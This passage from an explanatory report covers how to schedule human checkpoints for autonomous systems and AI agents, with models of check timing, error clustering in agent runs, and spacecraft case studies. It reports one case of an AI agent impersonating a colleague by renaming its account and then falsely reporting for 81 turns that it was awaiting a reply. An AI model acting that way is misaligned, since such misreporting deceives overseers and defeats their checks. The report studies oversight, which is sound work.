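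*V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks *j*. The algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues leave out *f* when comparing schedules, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

Their example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each check, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time. If only the last step remains, the user checks it, and there is a 15% chance of having to diagnose it, redo it and start that step again:

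*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4))

This gives *V*(4) ≈ 1.53. Working back in the same way gives *V*(2) ≈ 3.22, with the next check after step 5, and *V*(1) ≈ 5.48, with the next check after step 3. From the start of the task, a first check after step 2 gives:

*T*(0, 2) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (1 + 2 + *V*(0)) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48)

There is a 49% chance that both steps are right, a 30% chance that the first is wrong, and a 21% chance that the first is right and the second is wrong. The best schedule is to check after step 2 and again after step 5, which takes about 7.5 units in total. Making the first check after step 1 would raise the total to 7.7, and making it after step 3 would raise it to 7.9. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

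The schedule also covers what to do after an error. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the agent goes back and repeats it, and the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5.

Less reliable steps get more checks. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the model placed more of its checks there. When they gave all 16 steps the same success rate, the model placed a check after nearly every step if that rate was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end if it was 99%.

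### The study with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants each used both schedules on three tasks: online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each person also did one trial without an error. The agent was a simulation that always worked at the same speed and made mistakes copied from real agents.

Participants completed a task in an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. They spent more time on checks but less on diagnosis and redoing work, and each check was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps. Afterwards, 81% preferred the intermediate checks and 15% preferred the single one.

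Zhou and colleagues set the schedules by assuming that the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in the game. These rates came from earlier trial runs and don't measure how often current agents fail. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

The saving depended on where the error occurred. The model's schedule cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for middle ones, but added 4.5% for late ones. The experimenters chose those positions, so the average of 13.54% partly reflects their choice. The experiment had no group with a different schedule of intermediate checks. In separate simulations, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random, and the best random policies were only slightly slower than the model's schedule. Getting the number of checks roughly right therefore seems to matter more than choosing the exact steps, which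 fits the small differences between 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9 units in the five-step example.

The participants were at the screen throughout, so a check took only the seconds they spent looking. For an operator whom the system can reach only every six hours, *c* could include hours of waiting. The model would then space the checks further apart, which is reasonable if mistakes only waste time.

An agent often can't redo a step at sea or after it has sent a message. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system appears to be. Without these checks, a 99% reliable agent would not be checked until the end, even if step 8 permanently deleted a file.

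Saved work is not always safe to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. If the agent then crashes and restores its newest copy, it resumes from the failed edit. Even the approved version may be unusable if the approval has expired. The model, however, assumes that a verified step stays verified.

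A planner can use both methods on one task, using the lead-time calculation to set decision points before irreversible actions and Zhou and colleagues' model to space the checks in the reversible work between those points.

### Planners that choose who is in control

In the methods so far, the system does the work and a person answers questions. Some planners instead calculate when a person should take the controls. They usually use a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of a mission, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards and costs. The planner uses this model to compute a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

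In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues add the operator's attention to the state. Attention can rise only one level at a time, and the operator can take control only at the highest level. In each state, the planner chooses whether the robot or the person acts, what they do, and whether to ask for more or less attention. It weighs the reward in that state and the expected value of the states that follow against penalties for the action and for the attention.

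They tried this with a small robot that had to take photographs at three places on a grid, where some cells were too cluttered for it to cross easily alone. The robot drove itself through the open areas and asked for help in the cluttered ones. If the operator's attention had to rise by three levels, the robot would need to start asking at least three moves before it reached the clutter. The planner works out this lead time. It also gives each rise in attention a probability of success, because a busy operator may ignore the request.

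A late answer is safe only if the system can stay in a live state while it waits. Zilberstein calls a system *strong* if it always remains safe, given a realistic model of how slowly and how badly people may respond. On a large mission, nobody can plan for every possible state in advance. Zilberstein's proposal, still a hypothesis in 2015, is that the planner first find a partial plan that avoids every dead end, and only then look for the most efficient way to the goal.

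Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, look at the operator more closely. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft watches a network of roads with six waypoints, flying itself while the operator aims the camera. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road. Feng and colleagues chose the checkpoints themselves, and the planner finds the best route given those checkpoints.

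In the model, the operator's workload is equally likely to be low or high. A high workload lowers the chance of a good picture, for example from 90% to 80%. After a set number of camera tasks, the operator is tired, and the model multiplies both chances by a fatigue factor, such as 0.7. If the picture is bad, the aircraft circles and the operator tries again. Each circle takes 10 units of time, and each stretch of flight takes 60.

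The planner can then show how each operator's habits affect fuel use. On a mission to three waypoints, an operator who always avoids the restricted zones uses 8 units of fuel, while one who is willing to cross them uses 5. It can also show the trade-off between speed and risk. With one set of figures, the fastest plan takes about 400 units of time and enters a restricted zone 0.75 times on average, while a plan that never enters one takes at least 1,040. Changing how the operator chooses roads affected these results more than changing fatigue did.

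Feng and colleagues made up all these numbers, though they kept them consistent with general findings about human performance. The results therefore show what the method can calculate, but not how tired a real operator gets or how that fatigue affects a mission.

A second version of the model makes no assumption about which road the operator prefers and plans for the worst choices. If this worst-case operator made every choice, the aircraft could fly in circles forever, so Feng and colleagues gave the aircraft some probability of choosing the road itself. The more often it did so, the sooner it finished. This is weak evidence against consulting people, because the model assumed that they would choose badly. Feng and colleagues say that a real operator may step in because of something the model left out, which is a large part of the reason for having a decision point.

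Planners of this kind can come with mathematical proofs that a mission will meet its requirements. But *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that these proofs apply to the model, not the actual system.

### A known sequence of steps

All these methods assume the planner knows the sequence of steps in advance. The lead-time calculation requires the time when a choice will close. Zhou and colleagues' model requires the list of steps and a success rate for each. The planners for robots and aircraft allow for many branches, but only among the states and roads that someone has put into the model.

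Zhou and colleagues state that if an error sends the agent back but its list of steps stays the same, it can keep using the schedule it has already calculated. If the list changes, perhaps because a website works differently than the agent expected, the schedule must be recomputed.

The difference can be large even in the five-step example. After the check at step 2, three steps remain and the schedule has one more check, at the end. Suppose the agent now discovers it needs two extra steps between steps 3 and 4, each with a 70% chance of success. The same equation now gives a schedule with a check after each extra step and another at the end. Its expected time is 7.6 units, compared with 9.3 for the old schedule.

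An agent can redo this calculation almost instantly, provided that it knows about the extra steps. Nothing in the old schedule would reveal them.

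## Why events leave the planned sequence

The two extra steps in the last example came from a website that worked differently than the agent expected. Many surprises only delay a mission, and a planner can allow for them with spare time or fuel. Others cause a *divergence*, meaning that events differ from the plan enough to change what the operator would choose.

Divergence from the plan often begins with a *nonlinear effect*, one that is out of proportion to its cause. This can happen in four ways: a small forecast error can grow until the forecast is useless, conditions can cross a threshold, other people can react to the mission, or a system can build on its own mistakes and make more.

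### Drift that a safety margin can absorb

Suppose weed on the hull makes the survey vessel 2% slower than planned. It will be about five hours behind after 10 days and about ten hours behind after 20. The delay is proportional to the time at sea, so the planner can work out a margin for the whole voyage. If a steady headwind delays the vessel by another five hours every 10 days, the planner adds the two delays.

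*Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) defines a linear system as one whose output changes in proportion to its input and whose whole equals the sum of its parts. A nonlinear system lacks at least one of these properties, so a margin calculated by assuming both may be far too small.

### The forecast horizon

The vessel's dates also depend on where the ice edge will be, and errors in that kind of forecast can multiply. The applied mathematician Edward Lorenz found the best-known example in the early 1960s, in a computer model of the weather with only three equations. Their standard form is:

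d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Here *x*, *y* and *z* describe the state of the model's atmosphere, and each equation gives the rate at which one of them changes. Nothing in the model is random. But the second and third equations multiply two variables together, so nobody can solve for one variable separately from the others. Beyerchen attributes the whole difficulty to these products. Two runs that start almost identically soon follow quite different paths.

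While the gap between two such runs is small, it grows on average by a constant percentage per unit of time. If the forecast starts with an error *E*₀, the error after time *t* is:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × exp(λ*t*)

The growth rate λ equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the time the error takes to double. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches the largest value the decision can tolerate. Setting *E*(*T*) equal to that tolerance and taking logarithms gives:

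*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

*T* is the *forecast horizon*, which is how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough for the decision that rests on it.

As an invented example, suppose the forecast made in port puts the ice edge within 1 km of its true position, the error doubles every 2 days, and the planned routes still make sense if the error is no more than 32 km. The error reaches 32 km after five doublings, so the horizon is 10 days. Of the decision points on days 6, 12, 18 and 24, only the first falls within that horizon.

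A better starting measurement helps less than one might hope:

| Error at the start | Forecast horizon | Last decision point within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 days | Day 6 |
| 500 m | 12 days | Day 12 |
| 100 m | 16.6 days | Day 12 |
| 62.5 m | 18 days | Day 18 |
| 7.8 m | 24 days | Day 24 |

Making the first measurement ten times more accurate extends the useful forecast by only 6.6 days. To cover the last decision point, the planner would have to locate the ice edge to within 8 metres, and an edge made of loose floes hardly has a position that exact. Doubling the tolerance to 64 km, perhaps by carrying more fuel, adds 2 days. If the error grew by a steady 1 km a day, the original forecast would be good enough for 31 days, which is longer than the mission.

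The formula is only an approximation. The growth rate changes with the weather, so a calm week could extend the horizon. The formula also overestimates large errors. It gives 4,096 km by day 24, but a real error would level off once the forecast was no better than a guess based on past years.

Some quantities don't have this problem. Beyerchen quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny change in its future state. The vessel's fuel use at a given speed may be stable in this sense, even though the ice is not. So each decision has its own horizon, and a planner should calculate it for the quantity the decision depends on.

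Beyond the horizon, the forecast made in port gives the planner little reason to expect the ice to reach the fork in the route on day 12 rather than day 9 or day 15. The forecast date may still turn out to be right, but the planner should treat it as a provisional booking of the operator's time. New observations during the voyage can restart the forecast with a smaller error.

### Thresholds

A threshold can immediately turn a small difference into a large one, as with the vessel's contact times. In the earlier calculation, an operator who needed eight hours to choose a route had to receive the question at midnight. If the question is ready at 23:55, the operator gets to choose, but if it is ready ten minutes later, the vessel must hold it until 06:00 and the answer will come too late.

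The effects of separate delays also no longer simply add up. If the vessel would normally have the question ready at 23:45, one ten-minute delay does no harm, but two make the vessel miss the contact.

The planner knows where this threshold is, so they can guard against it, for example by having the question ready at 22:00. Ice is harder to guard against. A channel could narrow for a week without affecting the vessel and then close overnight, and the planner may not know how much wind it would take to close it.

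Beyerchen describes a simple device with the same difficulty, a pendulum that swings over magnets. It soon comes to rest over one magnet, but over three equally strong magnets it darts between them in a long, irregular path. Anyone who tries to repeat the release will almost certainly get a different path, although the general kind of motion is still predictable. Similarly, the vessel's planner might know that the voyage will end in the north, in the south or with an early return, without knowing which.

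### Eight events, 6,561 sequences

Even when planners know every possible outcome of every event, they may be unable to prepare for all the combinations. If a voyage contains eight events with three possible outcomes each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences. At one minute each, an operator would need about 109 hours to read them all.

The planned sequence is usually the most likely one, but it can still be unlikely. Suppose a mission has eight independent events, each with a 70% chance of going as expected. The chance that all eight do is 0.7⁸, or just under 6%.

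An operator would not have to plan for each of the 6,561 sequences separately, because many of them lead to the same choice. On day 18 it may matter only whether the vessel went north or south and whether its fuel is high, medium or low. An operator could think through those six cases before the voyage. For the same reason, planners that use Markov decision processes assign an action to each state rather than to each history. A damaged sonar would still create cases that nobody had prepared for.

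### Opponents who respond to the plan

People, unlike ice, may change course because a vessel is coming. Military writers have argued for two centuries about how far anyone can plan against an opponent, mostly by discussing the work of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*.

Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before scientists had the vocabulary for it. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match, in which the two wrestlers hold positions that neither could hold alone. An army's next move depends on how the enemy reacts to its last one, so neither side's plan determines what happens. Effects can also reinforce themselves, as when a defeat lowers morale, soldiers desert or abandon their weapons, and morale falls further. The course of a war can even change the political aims a government is fighting for.

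Clausewitz used the word *friction* for the countless minor incidents that make simple things difficult in war. Beyerchen stresses that friction is a normal part of how an army works, and that any minor incident may grow into a serious one. Nobody can calculate in advance which ones will. Statistics help with the kind of chance found in dice. They help much less when an unnoticed cause has a large effect later, or when matters that analysts treated as separate affect each other. The conclusion is that no analysis can predict the course of a particular war, and that commanders should study history to train their judgement and remain adaptable.

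Holmes, in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War*, replies that this kind of reading neglects how much Clausewitz cared about planning. A good plan predicts the enemy's responses and accounts for them, so they need not wreck it. Clausewitz admitted that friction makes any plan extremely hard to carry out, but in Holmes's view he expected gifted commanders to use their talent mainly to carry out the plan despite friction.

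This dispute is about what Clausewitz meant, so settling it would not show how predictable real opponents are. Still, if Holmes is right that planners can foresee many responses, they should list the likely ones and prepare a decision for each, as army staffs do when they war-game a plan. Beyerchen could accept such a list, since he grants that people can foresee general patterns, but it would be incomplete and any dates attached to it unreliable. It seems sensible, then, to tie decisions to what the opponent does rather than to dates, and to add a trigger for any action not on the list.

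Opponents can also react to the decision points. An opponent who learns that a vessel contacts its operator every six hours can act just after a contact, when the operator's next chance to respond is almost six hours away.

Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, doubts that better sensors will solve much of this, or that commanders will one day see and understand everything on a battlefield, as some US officers have predicted. The winning side in the 1991 Gulf War had far more advanced technology than the Germans who conquered France in 1940, yet Watts judges that friction hindered both about equally. Two campaigns are a small sample, and friction has no standard unit. Watts expects theories of war to give only what the economist Friedrich Hayek called pattern predictions, which cover the general features of an outcome but not its individual parts.

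### Whether one mistake leads to another

An AI agent that works alone on a program has no opponent, but it has to work with whatever it did earlier. The simplest model of a long task ignores this and assumes that each step has the same independent chance of error, ε. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, explains that the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, an agent completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

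In real runs, mistakes come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, with each step labeled right or wrong. Most of the tasks involved software engineering or operating a computer through a terminal.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
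| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

After a mistake, another mistake on the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely. This clustering produces more runs without mistakes, but also runs with many. If the software percentages held throughout a 28-step task, the average length in that data, about 42% of runs would contain no mistakes. If the same number of mistakes occurred independently, only about 25% would. This is a reason for supervisors to check soon after a first mistake rather than space all their checks evenly.

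A hard stretch of a task could cause both mistakes, so these figures do not show that the first caused the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate the two explanations. Researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's context, and its accuracy on later steps fell. Using a larger model did not remove the effect, but it was absent in versions of the models that reason before they answer. Mistakes therefore compound in some models, but this may be avoidable in others, and newer agents' mistakes may well cluster less than those Rahman and colleagues studied.

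Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on the feedback its environment gives. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved most of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but rarely had feedback good enough to fix it. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single mistake that decided the outcome. These failures built up gradually, so there was no obvious moment to consult a person.

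A second recent study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that faults start early. It examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. The original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between that fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

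In one case from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. From the outside, it would have seemed to be waiting properly at a decision point.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures can't show how often an early fault is harmless. They also used an AI model to label where each failure began. When they compared 88 of its labels with human judgements of the decisive mistake, the model had placed the origin earlier in 37 cases. This would be expected if faults come before the decisive mistake, but it could also mean that the model tended to pick early steps.

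### A model of clustered incidents

Yan and colleagues turn the idea that mistakes cluster into a forecast. They use a *Hawkes process*, a model in which every past incident temporarily raises the rate of new ones. In its simplest form, the rate at time *t* is:

rate(*t*) = μ + Σ *a* × exp(−β(*t* − *s*))

- μ is the background rate, at which incidents occur without any earlier incident.
- *s* is the time of a past incident, and the sum Σ runs over all of them.
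- *a* is the jump in the rate just after an incident.
- β is the speed at which the jump fades.

Each incident leads directly to *a*/β further incidents on average. If *a*/β is 0.5, the first incident leads to 0.5 more, those lead to 0.25 more, and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 incidents in a cluster. If *a*/β rises to 0.9, the average is 10. At 1 or above, clusters can grow without limit, so an agent that is only slightly more prone to build on its mistakes can need far more supervision.

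One account distinguishes two types of incident. A *state incident* is a false belief or claim about the project, and an *action incident* is an invalid action. An incident of either type can raise the rate of both types. About five minutes into one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained the step.

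The first test used AgentLogs, a collection of records from coding agents on GitHub. The team kept 163 sessions from five projects, fitted the model on 85 of them and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The comparison model used the same facts about each session but not earlier incidents. The score was log likelihood, measured in units called nats. It rises when a model gives a higher probability to what happened.

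The second test used ODCV-Bench, in which agents do office-style tasks with conflicting goals and rules. It covered 950 runs and 9,017 decisions, of which 270 contained a technical failure such as a malformed command. These records have no clock times, so the model used the number of decisions instead of minutes.

| What the model predicted | Gain from knowing past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
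| When incidents happen (AgentLogs) | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they happen and their type (AgentLogs) | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a decision fails (ODCV-Bench) | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

All three intervals lie above zero, so past incidents helped, but the gains are modest. A gain of 10.0 nats over 52 incidents is equivalent to making each one about 21% more likely under the model.

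The AgentLogs result is also less secure than its interval suggests. Only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. An earlier test on 26 sessions gave a timing gain of 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. The team enlarged the test set after exploring the data. Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory and accept that hidden differences in difficulty could produce the same clusters.

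The time scale limits who could use such a forecast. For AgentLogs, the influence of an incident was set to fade over 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. A warning that lasts a few minutes could help someone at a screen or make the agent pause by itself, but it would not help an operator who answers six hours later.

### A learned rule for taking back control

Yan and colleagues also trained a policy to decide when a person should take over from an AI, how carefully the person should check its work, and when to hand control back. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. Here the score rises with progress and final quality, and falls with human work, incidents, instability and changes of control. The policy sets the rate at which handovers occur rather than the exact moment of each one, so it could not replace an emergency stop.

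They tested the policy only in a simulation they had written themselves. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with a person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with a memory of recent incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
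| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

The learned policy beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the best available. Without the memory of recent incidents, it did worse than leaving a person in control throughout. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so retraining might have given somewhat different scores.

The amount of supervision the policy chose depended heavily, and about equally, on how likely incidents were to cause more incidents and on the cost of human work. When the AI started in control, a person was in charge 0.9% of the time if incidents had half the normal tendency to cause more, 46.4% at the normal level, and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Raising the cost of human work from 25% below normal to 25% above cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A planner who is even moderately wrong about either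 number could schedule several times as many consultations as needed, or far too few.

The simulation assumes that careful checking reduces the knock-on effect of incidents, but the two sets of real records did not test this. It also assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately, but something flagged a problem in only 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

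A separate checking program might find the hidden incidents. Rahman and colleagues tried six general-purpose models as checkers, but the best located the first mistake in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained for this task did better. Without such a checker, a supervisor who counts reported incidents would see few in many failing runs and leave the agent in control.

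## How planned checkpoints become obsolete in practice

Agents report their own trouble so incompletely that a supervisor also needs to check the plan. An *obsolete decision point* is one that will not occur, comes too late, or no longer matches the available choices. A fourth failure is easier to miss because the decision point seems to work. The system stops on time and sends a sensible question, but something it did earlier, or is doing elsewhere, has already settled what the operator cared about.

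| Failure | Sign to look for | Example for the survey vessel |
|---|---|---|
| The system never reaches the point | The expected time passes without a message, or the current route no longer leads there | The vessel turns for home on day 15, so the fuel question on day 18 never comes up |
| The question comes after the matter is settled | The answer would arrive after the choice closes | The vessel is ahead of schedule and passes the fork before the reply |
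| The question offers the wrong options | A listed option is impossible, or a possible one is missing | Ice has closed the southern route, and a channel has opened to the east |
| The real decision happens elsewhere | The system has used up fuel, time or money that the plan reserved for a later choice | A long detour on day 10 burns the fuel that the southern route needs |

### Four questions for each remaining point

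At every contact, the supervisor can go through the decision points that are left and ask:

1. On the present course, will the trigger still occur, and by when at the latest?
2. Is there still time for the question to go out and the answer to come back before the choice closes?
3. Can the system still carry out every option in the question, and has a new option appeared?
4. What will the system do before this point that it cannot undo, and would that settle the matter?

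Suppose that at noon on day 10 the vessel reports that a current has put it 15 hours ahead of schedule. It will now reach the fork at 03:00 on day 12 instead of 18:00. Under the plan, it would send the question at midnight, as day 12 begins, and receive the reply at 06:00, three hours after the fork. The vessel needs two hours to load a new route, so it must receive the answer by the midnight contact. The supervisor should therefore move the question to 18:00 on day 11, or to noon that day if the operator needs eight hours to decide.

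If a trigger will no longer occur, the supervisor can delete the decision point but should first check whether the decision still has to be made. A vessel on its way home doesn't need to be asked whether to continue the survey, but one that has only changed route still needs someone to decide about fuel, probably on a different day. If it's too late to move a question earlier, the supervisor can at least check that the default action still makes sense.

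The supervisor won't be able to answer some of these questions for a point beyond the forecast horizon, and should leave that point in place and try again at the next contact. Decisions made outside the planned points are the hardest to find because nobody listed them. The supervisor can look for them with little effort by comparing the fuel, time and money the system has used so far with what the plan expected.

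### A leaking asteroid sample

On 20 October 2020 the spacecraft OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds to collect dust and pebbles. It descended by itself, following instructions engineers had loaded beforehand, but people on Earth were to decide what happened next. NASA (2020) announced that day that the team would study pictures of the collector, then weigh the sample by extending the spacecraft's arm and slowly spinning the spacecraft. If the team was confident that the spacecraft had collected at least 60 grams, they would decide on 30 October to stow the sample in the return capsule. Otherwise the spacecraft would try again at a backup site on 12 January.

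This well-made decision point had a date, a question, evidence to answer it and a prepared action for either answer, but it was obsolete within two days. On 22 October, pictures showed a full collector with particles drifting out (NASA, 2020). Larger rocks had apparently wedged open the flap that should have sealed the sample in. Because any movement might shake out more, the team cancelled a braking burn planned for 23 October and the weighing planned for 24 October. "Time is of the essence," said Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's head of science, who decided to give up the measurement, according to SpaceNews. The team then brought the stowing forward from 2 November to 27 October (NASA, 2020).

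The trigger on 30 October was only a date, so it would still have occurred. But by then the sample would have leaked for eight more days, and the choice between stowing and trying again left out the option that now mattered, stowing at once without weighing. The most urgent problem, which the fourth question in the test would have caught, was the spin on 24 October. The planners had included it only to inform the decision, but it could have thrown away part of the sample.

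The team took the pictures to make sure the mechanism was undamaged before the weighing, not to look for a leak (Ma, Skeen and colleagues, 2021, *Alternative Sample Mass Measurement Technique for OSIRIS-REx Sample Collection Phase*). A narrower trigger, such as "consult if the collector looks less than half full", would not have fired. The team found the leak because it had scheduled a general inspection of the hardware before the next risky movement, and because people were free to notice something that wasn't on their list.

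The team also created new decision points. OSIRIS-REx normally ran a whole sequence of commands by itself, but it stowed the sample in stages. After each stage, it sent back data and pictures and waited for approval, which added about 37 minutes of signal travel. The team added more pictures to check that loose particles weren't in the way.

Skipping the weighing made the mass estimate less precise. In the last rehearsal, the spinning method had an uncertainty of 10.7 grams. Ma and colleagues later used data the spacecraft already had to estimate the mass at 250 grams, give or take 101. They compared how its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that control its orientation) responded to the same arm movement before and after the landing, since a heavier arm takes more momentum from the wheels. The uncertainty was roughly nine times larger, but even the low end of the estimate is well above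 60 grams, so it was precise enough for the original decision.

The cause was a nonlinear threshold effect. A few stones in the wrong place were enough to keep a flap from sealing, and this overturned a schedule that had taken years to prepare. An older forecasting error may have contributed. Ma and colleagues say that observations from Earth had predicted a surface of small, almost sand-like particles, but Bennu turned out to be much rockier.

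### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Operators gave it goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids and running the engine for up to 12 hours, and the program made and carried out its own plan. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team prepared for the experiment and what went wrong.

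The mission lost its first checkpoint before the experiment began. To build confidence, the team had meant to start with a 12-hour run that used a plan written on the ground and no engine thrust. If that succeeded, a six-day run with planning on board would follow. In March, new limits on the camera and engine forced the team to shorten the six-day run to two days. Then, on 6 May, an anomaly put the spacecraft into a protective mode, and recovery took about a week. With only one week left for the experiment, managers skipped the 12-hour run.

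Managers still had to decide whether the software could be trusted to plan for itself, which was the question behind that run, and they used tests on the ground to do so. This was reasonable. The short run probably wouldn't have exposed the fault that came later, since about 3,000 runs on Earth, by the count of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), hadn't exposed it either. But someone still has to answer a decision point's question after the point is deleted, so the supervisor who deletes it should write down who that is and what evidence they are using.

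Shortening the schedule from six days to two also made planning disproportionately harder. The planner had been able to use the spare time between activities to fit everything in, but now it had to keep undoing its choices and trying others, and it sometimes ran out of time. Engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change if the software had to replan. They tested 88 starting times at, near or between those moments and found two more bugs. The planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so they prepared a procedure for that too. A supervisor could similarly repeat the four questions around the moments when the structure of the remaining plan would change, instead of at regular intervals.

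When Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, the team was immediately surprised to see its planner working through the problem differently than in rehearsal. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the software was solving a slightly different problem from the one the team had rehearsed. This is a mild case of the real decision being made away from the planned checkpoint. The mismatch was a simple planning error that did no harm, and the planner handled the changed list well.

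The serious fault appeared at about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, when the software should already have ordered the engine to stop thrusting but hadn't. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a protection that lets only one part run a certain stretch of code at a time, so the outcome depended on which part got there first. The right one had always got there first on the ground. A tiny difference in timing was enough to make the program stick, but the remedy was to correct the code, not to improve a forecast.

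Remote Agent couldn't report the problem because the part that issued commands had stopped. Its telemetry otherwise looked healthy, but people noticed because they knew what should have happened by then. The team had produced a file of predicted events so that the right specialists would be at their desks (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). In rehearsal, operators watched the key events and took breaks in between, and during the flight the Remote Agent team kept watch around the clock. In ordinary deep-space operations, contact usually happens at scheduled times and a spacecraft generally cannot request prompt help (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*), so the stoppage could have lasted much longer on such a mission.

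Every decision point therefore needs a latest expected time. Silence after that time is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. One of the team's displays marked overdue steps, but it could not handle missing data packets and produced some false conclusions during the flight. The supervisor should check the data link before deciding the system is stuck.

*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) recounts that the operators responded to the silence by first sending commands that would reveal the state of the software without changing it, and some of these gave clues to the cause. They stopped the experiment late on Tuesday afternoon, and a back-up command then shut the engine off. Remote Agent had issued that command when it started the engine, so it had in effect set its own default action before it got stuck.

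By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. Working overnight, the team designed and tested a new six-hour run in about 10 hours to meet the rest. It also wrote a fix for the bug, but managers decided not to send it because they thought it hadn't been tested enough and the bug was very unlikely to recur. During the new run on Friday, the software lost a message about the state of the engine, and its record of the engine's state became wrong. This second technical fault proved harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives.

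### Mars rovers and the arrival of data

Rover teams on Earth can respond to events on Mars only after the data arrive. They need these data because, according to *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers*, terrain and rover movements are so uncertain that the team must see the results of some activities before it can plan others.

*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes the planning cycle for the Curiosity rover. A strategic plan covers weeks or months and might include a route up a mountain. A look-ahead plan covers about a week and divides up energy, time and data. The tactical plan contains the exact commands, usually for one *sol*, or Martian day. The rover sends its latest data late in its day, and the team plans during the Martian night and sends new commands in the morning.

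A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that works on Mars time has to start 40 minutes later each day. That is exhausting, and Curiosity's team did it for only the first three months. Since then, the data have often arrived while the team was off duty, too late to finish a new plan before the next Martian morning. The team calls such a day a *restricted sol* and usually avoids long drives on it, because the rover would end up somewhere new and the team wouldn't have the pictures needed to plan the following day's work. The same applies to plans that cover a weekend.

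The team deliberately limits what can change between two decisions so that the next question will still fit the situation. The rover explores less as a result. The method works because most of the Martian surface, unlike sea ice, does not move while the rover waits.

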